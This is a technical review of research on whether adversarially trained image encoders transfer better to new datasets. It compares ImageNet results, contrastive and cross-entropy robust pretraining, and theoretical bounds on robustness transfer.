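Adversarially trained features often transfer better than ordinary ones on clean images, at least in convolutional networks with a frozen encoder. The gain is large when the new task has small, blurry images. On sharp photographs it is usually small, and with a large perturbation budget the features transfer worse than ordinary ones. The main experiments used cross-entropy for both adversarial and ordinary training, so they measure the effect of adversarial training but don't compare robust losses.

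It wasn't obvious that adversarial training would improve transfer. It lowers accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks that are more accurate on ImageNet usually transfer better. But adversarial training also forces a network to ignore tiny changes that people also ignore, which might lead to features closer to the ones people use.

### The ImageNet experiments

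Salman and colleagues trained four sizes of ResNet on ImageNet, from ResNet-18 to a 50-layer network four times the usual width. They trained each size both in the ordinary way and with adversarial cross-entropy at $\ell_2$ budgets between 0.01 and 5. They reused the encoders on 12 other datasets, training and testing on clean images, and averaged the results of ten trials. For each entry below, they picked the best architecture and, for the robust networks, the best budget.

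| Dataset | Linear probing, ordinary | Linear probing, robust | Full fine-tuning, ordinary | Full fine-tuning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Birdsnap | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Caltech-101 | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Caltech-256 | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
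| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Textures (DTD) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |

With linear probing, the robust encoders did better than ordinary ones on every dataset, though by less than a quarter of a point on textures, flowers and pets. With full fine-tuning, they led by 0.5 to 3 points on eight datasets and tied on the other four. The gaps probably shrink because full fine-tuning can replace features that don't suit the new task. Robust encoders were also better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects in photographs.

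These figures overstate the effect of robustness on some datasets, because the robust and ordinary encoders being compared could have different architectures. On Aircraft, for example, the best robust encoder was the widest network and the best ordinary one was the smallest. When both encoders are ResNet-50s, the linear-probing gain is still 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on Aircraft, but the gain falls from 3.6 points to 0.5 on Food and from 2.8 to 0.1 on SUN397.

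The widest network's results are also odd. Training it with a budget of 0.01 raised its linear-probing accuracy from 79.81% to 89.90% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.04% to 69.26% on Food. Spread evenly over a 224×224 image, that budget changes each intensity by less than a hundredth of one level. In the three smaller networks, the same budget changed CIFAR-10 accuracy by between −1.6 and +2.5 points. An attack this weak is unlikely to have caused a ten-point gain, so the two training runs probably differed in some other way. The anomaly also weakens another of the paper's findings, that extra width helps robust networks transfer but not ordinary ones, because the widest ordinary network seems to perform unusually poorly.

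### Accuracy and robustness pull in opposite directions

Salman and colleagues propose that a larger budget makes the features more robust, which helps transfer, but also lowers accuracy on ImageNet, which hurts transfer. For ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy falls from 75.80% with ordinary training to 70.43% at a budget of 1 and 56.13% at a budget of 5.

To separate the effects of ImageNet accuracy and robustness, they trained six more architectures, all at a budget of 3, and fully fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. With robustness held fixed, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among the robust networks ($R^2 = 0.97$), compared with 79% among ordinary networks of the same six designs. Robustness also had an effect within a single design. Adversarial training lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a DenseNet-161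 from 77.37% to 66.12% but raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 97.84% to 98.67%.

An ordinary network can also transfer better than a robust one. On Pets, the same robust DenseNet scored 91.85%, against 94.55% for the ordinary one. ImageNet accuracy correlated more strongly with transfer performance for robust networks than for ordinary ones on only three of the seven target datasets, and six networks are few for estimating a correlation. The evidence suggests that both properties matter, but doesn't show how to trade one against the other.

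### Why the best budget depends on the dataset

For linear probing with a ResNet-50, a budget of 3 worked best on CIFAR-10, and one a hundred times smaller worked best on Pets. Salman and colleagues suspect that the best budget depends on how fine the differences between classes are. They illustrate this with two classes of images in which every pixel is 0 except one, which is $\delta$ in one class and 0 in the other. An ordinary encoder can tell the classes apart however small $\delta$ is, but an encoder trained to ignore all changes up to $\varepsilon$ may treat the two images as the same whenever $\delta < \varepsilon$.

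Image size matters because the encoder expects 224×224-pixel images. Enlarging a 32×32 CIFAR image to that size turns each pixel into a block of about 7×7 pixels, which makes the $\ell_2$ distance between two images about seven times larger. A perturbation budget large enough to hide the difference between two sharp photographs can therefore be too small to hide the difference between two enlarged CIFAR images.

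As a test, they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32×32, then enlarged them again. The table gives linear-probing accuracy for ResNet-50, with the best budget in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Best robust | Robust, ε = 5 | Shrunk: ordinary | Shrunk: best robust | Shrunk: robust, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 94.77% (3) | 94.16% | 79.63% | 94.81% (3) | 94.23% |
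| Aircraft | 37.27% | 41.83% (1) | 37.65% | 15.87% | 28.59% (3) | 28.35% |
| Flowers | 91.28% | 91.26% (0.1) | 83.85% | 66.65% | 78.31% (3) | 75.71% |
| Food | 65.49% | 65.95% (0.05) | 55.77% | 36.46% | 46.45% (3) | 44.44% |
| Pets | 90.92% | 91.27% (0.03) | 76.69% | 53.98% | 70.16% (1) | 64.37% |
| SUN397 | 54.69% | 54.82% (0.01) | 46.84% | 23.62% | 33.90% (3) | 33.58% |

When their images are shrunk, the other datasets behave like CIFAR-10. The best budgets rise to between 1 and 3, and robust encoders gain 10 to 16 points, whereas most gained almost nothing before shrinking. An encoder trained with a budget of 5 loses 14 points on the original Pets images but gains 10 on the shrunk ones.

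This fits the explanation, but shrinking an image also removes the fine detail that ordinary encoders may rely on most, so they might do badly simply because the images are blurry, whatever the distance between classes. Salman and colleagues don't treat the test as conclusive. Under either explanation, the very large gains on CIFAR are weak evidence of what to expect on sharp photographs. Someone reusing a robust ImageNet encoder on such photographs should start with a budget well below 1 and expect a modest gain at best.

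### Small datasets, shape and texture

In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) studied how the gain from adversarial training depends on the number of training images for the new task. They started from four ImageNet ResNet-50s, one ordinary and three adversarially trained, and fine-tuned zero to nine of the last convolutional blocks on clean images. They trained 14,400 networks in total, using six target datasets, ten training-set sizes and about fifteen repeats of each combination.

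The encoder trained at an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 beat the ordinary one on all six datasets, and its lead was largest when there were few training images. It also learned faster, and with 3,200 training images it was already ahead after 11 passes through the data. The gains were greatest on house numbers (SVHN) and handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST), the datasets least like ImageNet. However, the images in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and KMNIST are all 32×32 pixels or smaller, so the same image-size effect probably contributed to these results.

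Utrera and colleagues recommend a smaller budget for CIFAR than for their other datasets, because CIFAR resembles ImageNet and a strong attack would destroy low-level features that both share. Salman and colleagues found that CIFAR tolerates a larger budget than most datasets. These findings are compatible because Utrera and colleagues compare CIFAR with other sets of small images, while Salman and colleagues compare it mainly with sharp photographs. Resolution and similarity to ImageNet could both affect the best budget.

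These results are harder to reconcile with those of Shafahi and colleagues, who found that a robust ImageNet network had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR than an ordinary one. Utrera and colleagues point out that this network used an $\ell_\infty$ budget, while theirs used $\ell_2$. That difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Salman and colleagues also tested $\ell_\infty$ budgets, and at 4/255 their ResNet-50 reached 93.35% on CIFAR-10 with linear probing, against 78.16% for the ordinary network. The drop in accuracy that Shafahi and colleagues measured when moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 is easier to explain, because the encoder had learned from images as small as the new ones, so nothing enlarged the differences between classes.

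Utrera and colleagues suggest that robust features transfer well because they capture shape more than texture. They tested this on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps the shapes in each photograph but replaces the textures with those of paintings. Without retraining, the robust network classified 20.1% of these images correctly and the ordinary one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on such images, the scores were 64.2% and 36.1%. The robust network also did better on Caltech-101 photographs after the researchers lowered the resolution or filtered out fine detail.

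A preference for shape can't be the full explanation, though. Salman and colleagues compared adversarially trained encoders with encoders trained on Stylized ImageNet, which also learn to ignore texture. The adversarially trained ones transferred better on every dataset the researchers tested.

The broader idea that robust features resemble human ones also has limits. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used 1,008 images, each generated so that two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed about it, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. The four classifiers used to make the images, two of them transformers, each agreed with people about half the time. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because exactly one classifier in each pair must match any given answer. Results from 17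 other robust classifiers are more informative. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The experiment didn't include ordinary networks, so robust features may still be more human-like than ordinary ones, as earlier tests on small images suggested.

### What fragile features contribute

Another explanation is that adversarial training discourages non-robust features, which are patterns that help ordinary networks predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. If these patterns are useful only in the setting where the network learned them, discouraging them should lower accuracy more in that setting than elsewhere.

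Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found this pattern in medical images, using TRADES. Robust networks did better on degraded images in four of five datasets. On tissue images (PathMNIST), accuracy averaged over the classes was 88.55% for an ordinary network and 76.08% for a robust one. When they degraded the test images, for example by blurring them or adding noise, accuracy fell to 24.89% for the ordinary network and 45.78% for the robust one. The classes stayed the same, so this is evidence about changed conditions, not new tasks.

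*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also varies the way the network learns. Non-robust features taken from an ordinary classifier were useful for training another classifier, but much less useful for methods that learn without labels, such as SimCLR. Robust features remained useful for both. Non-robust features therefore seem to be shortcuts for one kind of training, which would help explain why an encoder can lose them and still transfer well.

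### The feature purification theory

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, offer a mathematical account of what adversarial training does to individual hidden units. They build on earlier work that called the effect feature purification. In their model, an image has $d$ underlying features, listed in $x$, but only about $k$ of them are active (not zero) at once. The network sees a mixture of them:

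$$z = Mx + \xi,$$

where $M$ is a fixed rotation and $\xi$ is noise. The label depends on a weighted sum of the features in $x$. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit $h$ adds up its inputs and passes on the total only if it exceeds a threshold $b_h$:

$$f(z) = \sum_h a_h\, \sigma(w_h^\top z, b_h), \qquad \sigma(v, b) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } |v| \ge b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

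During pretraining for classification, the output weights $a_h$ stay fixed at 1 and only the hidden layer learns. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Many different hidden layers achieve almost the lowest possible clean loss. A unit can respond to one feature or to a mixture of several, as long as the total weight on each feature comes out right. Clean training therefore has no reason to prefer unmixed units.
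2. The difference matters under attack. Suppose a photograph of a car has active features for wheels and windows but none for wings. If one unit responds to both wheels and wings, the wheels switch it on, and an attacker can then change its output by adding a faint trace of wings. A unit that responds only to wings stays below its threshold and ignores the trace.
3. With unmixed units, an attacker can exploit only the weights of the $k$ active features, and the loss rises by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$. If each unit mixes $m$ features, the rise can be proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{mk}$. With ten active features and four features per unit, the attack does up to twice as much damage.
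4. Minimising the adversarial loss therefore leaves almost every unit with a single feature.

A similar result holds for contrastive pretraining, but the effect comes almost entirely from non-matching pairs. The loss multiplies the features of one image by those of the other. When two views match, a feature that is inactive in one is also inactive in the other, so anything the attacker adds to it is multiplied by zero. In a non-matching pair, that feature may be active in the other image, so the attack changes the product.

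To transfer to a new task, Xing and colleagues keep the hidden layer and train new output weights on clean images (standard linear probing). They prove that if each hidden unit has exactly one feature, an attack on the new task raises the loss only by an amount of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$. The loss rises much more for some encoders with the lowest clean pretraining loss. The proof assumes that the new task mixes its features with the same $M$, that the features are independent and sparse, and that the attack is small. It also assumes the best possible hidden layer, which training might not find, and a network far simpler than a ResNet.

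The theorem is about robustness transfer, so it doesn't explain the clean gains that Salman and colleagues measured. The theory predicts that adversarial training slightly raises the clean loss on the pretraining task. Clean accuracy also fell in the experiments by Xing and colleagues, who pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and trained new heads on clean images from the same dataset. Adversarial pretraining lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 84.7% and raised robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 0.1% to 42.9%. Purification may also make features easier to recombine for a new task, but that would need a separate argument.

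*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) reports a similar theoretical result for simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. After adversarial pretraining, a deep enough network approaches the best possible robust accuracy on unseen tasks of the same family, even though the examples in its input are clean. However, it needs more examples than a network with ordinary pretraining, and its clean accuracy can be lower even with unlimited data.

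### Transformers and larger pretraining sets

The evidence on larger models comes mostly from image-text models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with their captions. They can classify images from a new dataset by comparing each image with the class names, without a new head or further training. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a large transformer, ΔCLIP, to match images with captions on a billion-scale set of web images, attacking the images from the start of training. The table compares ΔCLIP's clean accuracy with that of two ordinary models.

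| Dataset | ΔCLIP (robust) | OpenAI CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 91.7% | 79.4% | 89.6% |
| Aircraft | 40.3% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 74.4% | 77.4% |
| Flowers | 77.0% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Pets | 92.1% | 93.6% | 91.9% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 37.8% | 61.4% | 62.3% |

ΔCLIP does about as well as the ordinary models or better, except on satellite images. But it is a larger network than either of them and learned from more images and better captions. The comparison therefore suggests that adversarial pretraining at this scale need not reduce clean transfer much, but it can't show that adversarial pretraining improves clean transfer. ΔCLIP also used a contrastive loss, so this is not a direct repeat of the ImageNet experiments.

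On a narrower task, judging which of two altered images looks more like the original, adversarially robust versions of CLIP do slightly better than ordinary ones. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), robust and ordinary encoders had similar clean accuracy after fine-tuning on one set of human judgements, but the robust ones did better on a second set they had not trained on.

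In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) report clearly worse performance on clean images. They connected adversarially pretrained transformers to a language model that describes images and answers questions about them. Their largest encoder scored 110.4 for captions on clean images, compared with 126.5 for ordinary CLIP, and accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 44.1% to 24.3%. The explanation based on image resolution would predict a large drop on these questions, because reading small print depends on fine detail. Yet ΔCLIP in the same role scored 45.1% on questions of this kind, just below the 46.1% of an ordinary encoder. The difference may be because the encoders in *Robust-LLaVA* finished their training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while ΔCLIP kept learning from captions to the end.

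## Do contrastive losses give more transferable robust features than cross-entropy?

Some contrastive methods keep more robustness on a new dataset than adversarial cross-entropy does, by about one to eight percentage points under AutoAttack. Others keep less, and accuracy on the new dataset's clean images can be higher or lower than with cross-entropy. The contrastive loss probably explains only part of the gains, because these methods also differ from the baseline in what they attack, how they alter the images and how long they train.

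### Transfer from CIFAR to STL-10

Fan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with each loss, then reused them on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but has larger images from ImageNet. Robust accuracy in the table is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Full fine-tuning used TRADES for every encoder.

| Adaptation | Pretraining loss | From CIFAR-10: clean | From CIFAR-10: robust | From CIFAR-100: clean | From CIFAR-100: robust |
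|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard linear probing | Adversarial cross-entropy | 54.70% | 22.26% | 51.11% | 19.54% |
| Standard linear probing | RoCL | 54.56% | 18.65% | 47.86% | 12.39% |
| Standard linear probing | ACL | 55.81% | 25.29% | 45.91% | 21.75% |
| Standard linear probing | AdvCL | 63.73% | 25.74% | 50.71% | 20.86% |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | Adversarial cross-entropy | 62.78% | 33.10% | 55.85% | 29.18% |
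| Adversarial full fine-tuning | RoCL | 61.75% | 29.40% | 57.83% | 27.55% |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | ACL | 62.65% | 32.50% | 57.16% | 28.68% |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | AdvCL | 63.52% | 34.70% | 61.56% | 30.51% |

In linear-probing transfer from CIFAR-10, AdvCL beat adversarial cross-entropy by 9.0 points in clean accuracy and 3.5 in robust accuracy. ACL gained nearly as much robustness but only about one point of clean accuracy. RoCL matched cross-entropy on clean images but was 3.6 points less robust, so a contrastive loss doesn't guarantee better transfer.

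The order changes when the encoders are trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes have little overlap with those of STL-10. Cross-entropy has the best clean accuracy. ACL has the best robust accuracy, 2.2 points above cross-entropy, but its clean accuracy is 5.2 points lower. AdvCL is close to the best on both measures.

After adversarial full fine-tuning, cross-entropy pretraining on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 gives higher robust accuracy than RoCL and ACL. AdvCL beats cross-entropy by 1.6 points when pretrained on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 points when pretrained on CIFAR-100. Fan and colleagues report only the best model for each setting and do not report how much results vary between runs, so leads this small are weak evidence that AdvCL is better.

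AdvCL's lead over cross-entropy also depends on the attack. When transferring from CIFAR-100 to STL-10 with linear probing, AdvCL leads by 6.7 points under twenty-step PGD but by only 1.3 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 itself, the lead falls from 6.1 points to 0.4. Fan and colleagues also transferred to STL-10 from house numbers (SVHN) and from a reduced version of ImageNet, where AdvCL led by 6.7 and 8.6 points. They measured those leads only with PGD, so the leads may be much smaller under AutoAttack. On clean images, AdvCL led by less than two points with either source dataset.

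### How much of the gain comes from the contrastive loss?

AdvCL's loss includes adversarial cross-entropy on the cluster labels, with a weight of 0.2, so the method isn't purely contrastive. Fan and colleagues changed its components one at a time on CIFAR-10, using standard linear probing and twenty-step PGD.

| Version of AdvCL | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack one of the two random views | 77.07% | 42.12% |
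| Attack both random views | 73.12% | 42.48% |
| Attack both, and keep clean copies of them | 74.22% | 43.51% |
| Attack the full image | 80.17% | 50.19% |
| Attack the full image, with a high-frequency view (full method) | 80.85% | 50.45% |
| Full method without cluster labels | 77.73% | 48.89% |
| Adversarial cross-entropy, for comparison | 79.77% | 44.40% |

Attacking the full image instead of random views raised robust accuracy by seven to eight points with the same type of loss. The versions that attack random views are all less robust than the cross-entropy encoder, so the choice of what to attack may partly explain why earlier contrastive methods were weak.

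The version without cluster labels is the best evidence for the contrastive loss. It uses no class information and still beats cross-entropy by 4.5 points under PGD, although its clean accuracy is two points lower. But the full method's six-point lead under PGD almost disappeared under AutoAttack, so this smaller lead might also disappear under AutoAttack.

The best cluster labels came from a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet, with the images divided into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters and a separate head for each division. The extra ImageNet data explains little of the benefit on CIFAR-10. With ten clusters, labels from a network trained only on CIFAR-10 gave 80.34% clean and 50.10% robust accuracy, compared with 79.93% and 50.12% for labels from one trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet network could matter more for transfer to STL-10, whose photographs come from ImageNet, but Fan and colleagues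 ran this comparison only on CIFAR-10.

Training length differs even more. The contrastive encoders trained for 1,000 passes through the data and the cross-entropy encoder for 200. Based on the published times per pass on the same hardware, training takes about 105 hours for AdvCL, 35 for ACL and 4 for cross-entropy. A fairer test would compare each loss at its own best stopping point, because training the cross-entropy encoder for 1,000 passes would expose it to the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found.

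The cross-entropy encoder was probably weaker than it could have been. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.53% with a new head and 21.61% after adversarial full fine-tuning. Wang, Ye and colleagues reached 25.02% with the same architecture and plain adversarial cross-entropy. That gap of more than three points is about as large as AdvCL's robustness lead on STL-10, so a better baseline might remove much of the lead.

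### What DeACL adds

DeACL allows a cleaner test because it separates the contrastive stage, which produces an ordinary encoder, from the adversarial stage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* and varied the two stages separately. They tested it only on the pretraining dataset, so their results cover a change of training objective but not a change of images.

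With standard linear probing on CIFAR-10, DeACL had 80.17% clean accuracy and 45.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 2.7 points higher than AdvCL's, and it took 0.45 GPU-days of computing, compared with 12.6 for AdvCL. On CIFAR-100, DeACL led AdvCL by 4.5 points in clean accuracy but only 0.6 in robust accuracy.

Adding a contrastive term to the adversarial stage, so that the robust encoder also pushed different images apart, lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.31% to 34.18% and clean accuracy from 80.17% to 72.19%. Every image already has its own target at that stage, so the contrastive term isn't needed to keep different images apart, and it seems to interfere with training.

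Two ordinary training settings had effects just as large:

- **Image alterations.** DeACL uses only mild crops and flips in the adversarial stage. Applying SimCLR's strong alterations to the attacked images cut robust accuracy to 7.62% but left clean accuracy at 79.93%. This agrees with the AdvCL result for attacks on random views.
- **Weight decay.** This setting shrinks the weights slightly at each training step. Reducing it from 0.0005, the usual value in adversarial training, to 0.000001 cut robust accuracy to 34.77%. RoCL and ACL both use the lower value.

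A contrastive loss does seem useful in the first stage. DeACL was more robust when the ordinary encoder came from SimCLR (45.31%) or MoCo v2 (46.29%), which are contrastive, than from any of three non-contrastive methods (41.31% to 44.14%). The non-contrastive encoders gave slightly higher clean accuracy.

Contrastive losses also do much better than older ways of training robust encoders without labels. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, ACL had 39.13% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with linear probing, compared with 16.07% for an older method that combines several puzzle-like tasks. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) lists three encoders from the same line of work as the older method, adversarially trained on tasks such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. After supervised training on clean images, they had 79% to 87% clean accuracy but only 3% to 18% robust accuracy.

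### Later contrastive methods on new datasets

Two refinements of ACL transfer better than AdvCL. DynACL starts with strong image alterations and gradually weakens them, while giving more weight to the contrastive loss on attacked images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduce the other in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*. They assume that an image has content, which determines its class, and style, such as colouring, which doesn't. Their penalty, AIR, compares two random alterations of an image and penalises any difference in how well an attacked view matches its own image rather than others in the batch. A second penalty does the same for clean views.

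The table shows transfer to STL-10 with standard linear probing and AutoAttack. The cross-entropy figures come from Fan and colleagues, because Xu and colleagues did not test an encoder trained with cross-entropy. The two papers' results for ACL differ by less than a point, so comparing figures across them is reasonable.

| Pretraining | From CIFAR-10: clean | From CIFAR-10: robust | From CIFAR-100: clean | From CIFAR-100: robust |
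|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 54.70% | 22.26% | 51.11% | 19.54% |
| ACL | 56.53% | 25.41% | 46.19% | 21.77% |
| ACL with AIR | 61.91% | 28.00% | 51.52% | 22.44% |
| DynACL | 52.45% | 28.52% | 47.54% | 23.17% |
| DynACL with AIR | 54.59% | 29.88% | 48.20% | 23.24% |

These results are the strongest case for contrastive pretraining. ACL with AIR beats the cross-entropy encoder on both clean accuracy and robustness from both datasets, though its lead in clean accuracy from CIFAR-100 is only 0.4 points. DynACL with AIR is the most robust, by 7.6 points from CIFAR-10 and 3.7 from CIFAR-100, but its clean accuracy is no better than cross-entropy's from CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points worse from CIFAR-100. The baseline may be weak here too, although a lead of 7.6 points is harder to explain that way.

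How the new head is trained can matter as much as the pretraining method. Xu and colleagues also used AutoLoRa, which sets the learning rate and other settings automatically. In linear probing from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, AutoLoRa raised DynACL's clean accuracy from 52.45% to 58.24%. With AutoLoRa, adding AIR to DynACL improved clean accuracy by 2.3 points but robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so most of AIR's robustness gain disappeared.

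### Why a new head can lose robustness

Adversarial cross-entropy makes a network's class scores stable under attack, but those scores depend on the head used in training. Suppose an encoder produces two features, and an attack can barely change the first but can change the second a lot. If the original head ignores the second feature, the network is robust. But if a new task needs that feature, a new head will use it, and the attack will work. Training the new head on clean images doesn't prevent this, because it provides no information about which features are fragile.

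On CIFAR-10, Fan and colleagues found that training the head on adversarial examples raised robust accuracy under PGD by 3.6 points for RoCL, 2.5 for ACL and 1.6 for AdvCL. AdvCL's smaller gain suggests that its features were already more stable.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned this dependence on the encoder into a bound. Let $g(x)$ be the features of an image and $W_j$ the head's weights for class $j$. For cross-entropy on any set of $n$ images,

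$$L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; 2\, \max_j \|W_j\|_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} \|g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i)\|_2.$$

The last factor, which they call the adversarial sensitivity score, is the average distance that an attack can move the features. The proof has two main steps:

1. Each score is the product of the features and one set of weights, so an attack can change it by at most the length of those weights times the distance the features move.
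2. Cross-entropy can change by at most twice the largest change in any score.

The bound holds whatever loss trained the encoder, but it is loose. For an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and reused on CIFAR-10, the largest weight length was 4.4 and the sensitivity score was 0.98, so the bound allows the loss to rise by up to 8.6 under attack, but it rose by only 0.74. Penalizing large head weights reduced this rise to 0.46, in line with the theory. A smaller rise does not necessarily mean higher robust accuracy, because rescaling the weights changes the loss without changing any classification.

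A second theorem covers individual images. If the network puts an image in class $y$, no attack can change that answer as long as the features move no farther than

$$\min_{j \neq y} \frac{s_y - s_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

If the correct class scores 3 points higher than a rival and their weight vectors are a distance of 2 apart, an attack must move the features by at least 1.5 to make the rival win. On CIFAR-10, 13.4% of the test images met the theorem's condition, and all of them withstood the attack. In total, 42.2% of the test images withstood it, so the theorem identifies only about a third of the robust images.

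Nern and colleagues then used linear probing to measure transfer from two encoders trained with adversarial cross-entropy. The Intel Image dataset contains photographs of scenery, and Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Pretraining data | New task | Sensitivity score | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84.0% | 56.2% |
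| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |

The second encoder had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet. An attack could move its features about 12 times as far on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and 42 times as far on Fashion-MNIST, and most or all of the robustness disappeared. Clean accuracy remained high on both, so the large gains in clean transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 that Salman and colleagues found do not imply that robustness transfers too.

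Anyone with unlabelled images from the new task can compute the sensitivity score before training a head. A score much higher than the one on the pretraining data is a warning that linear probing will not preserve robustness.

### The theoretical case for a contrastive loss

If robustness transfer depends on how far the features move, a loss that holds them still should help. Contrastive losses do this directly by matching an attacked image with its clean version. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, prove a bound of this kind:

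$$L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; K \sqrt{2 - 2\tau\,\big(\ln(M+1) - L_{\text{con}}\big)}.$$

$L_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss under attack, $M$ is the number of negatives, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $K$ is a limit on how fast the head's loss changes as the features move. The square root is an upper estimate of the distance between attacked and clean features. If both feature vectors have length 1 and their similarity is 0.9, that distance is $\sqrt{2 - 1.8} \approx 0.45$. With $K = 2$, the attack can raise the loss by at most 0.9.

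The theorem supports contrastive pretraining but doesn't show that it beats cross-entropy, which may also produce stable features. It also doesn't fully cover the transfer experiments, for two reasons. First, most contrastive methods compute the loss after a projection head that they later discard, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the encoder's features are stable. Second, the contrastive loss has to be low on the new task's images, and Nern and colleagues show that features can become much less stable when the images change.

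In transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, encoders trained with the same loss can differ widely in robustness. The cross-entropy encoder of Shafahi and colleagues had 72.05% clean accuracy and 17.70% robust accuracy under PGD, while the one that Nern and colleagues took from RobustBench had 70.9% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy, a robustness gap of more than 24 points. With standard linear probing, the four contrastive encoders of Xu and colleagues had 59% to 65% clean accuracy and 19% to 26% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Both cross-entropy encoders had higher clean accuracy than all the contrastive ones, but the networks and attacks differ, so these figures can't rank the losses.

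### Two recent studies of self-supervised models

Two studies from 2025 compare more kinds of self-supervised training, which learns without labels. Only one of them trained its models adversarially.

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (Ghofrani and Jamshidi, 2025) compares SimCLR with EMP-SSL, a non-contrastive method. Instead of using negatives, EMP-SSL takes many crops of each image, pulls their features towards the average, and penalises redundancy among the features. The study also tries "free" adversarial training, which saves time by using the same gradient computation to update both the attack and the weights. All the models are ResNet-18s, tested on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255. The self-supervised models have a head trained on adversarial examples from the same dataset, so the study does not measure transfer to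 new datasets.

| Adversarial training method | Passes through the data | Minutes | Clean | Robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, 2 crops | 500 | 934 | 72.86% | 16.81% |
| EMP-SSL, 16 crops | 30 | 530 | 76.55% | 28.49% |
| SimCLR, 2 crops, free | 100 | 157 | 69.97% | 30.84% |
| EMP-SSL, 16 crops, free | 6 | 97 | 71.89% | 34.94% |
| Supervised, free | 300 | 360 | 74.63% | 23.75% |

The non-contrastive method beats SimCLR on both measures, with and without free training. With free training, it leads by 2.6 points in robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But it also uses eight times as many crops per image, so the loss may not explain its lead. Switching SimCLR to free training and fewer passes raised its robust accuracy by 14 points with the same loss.

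The supervised model scores far below the 52.2% that another ResNet-18 reached with adversarial cross-entropy under PGD at the same budget. The study is therefore useful evidence about training time, but not evidence that training without labels gives more robustness than cross-entropy.

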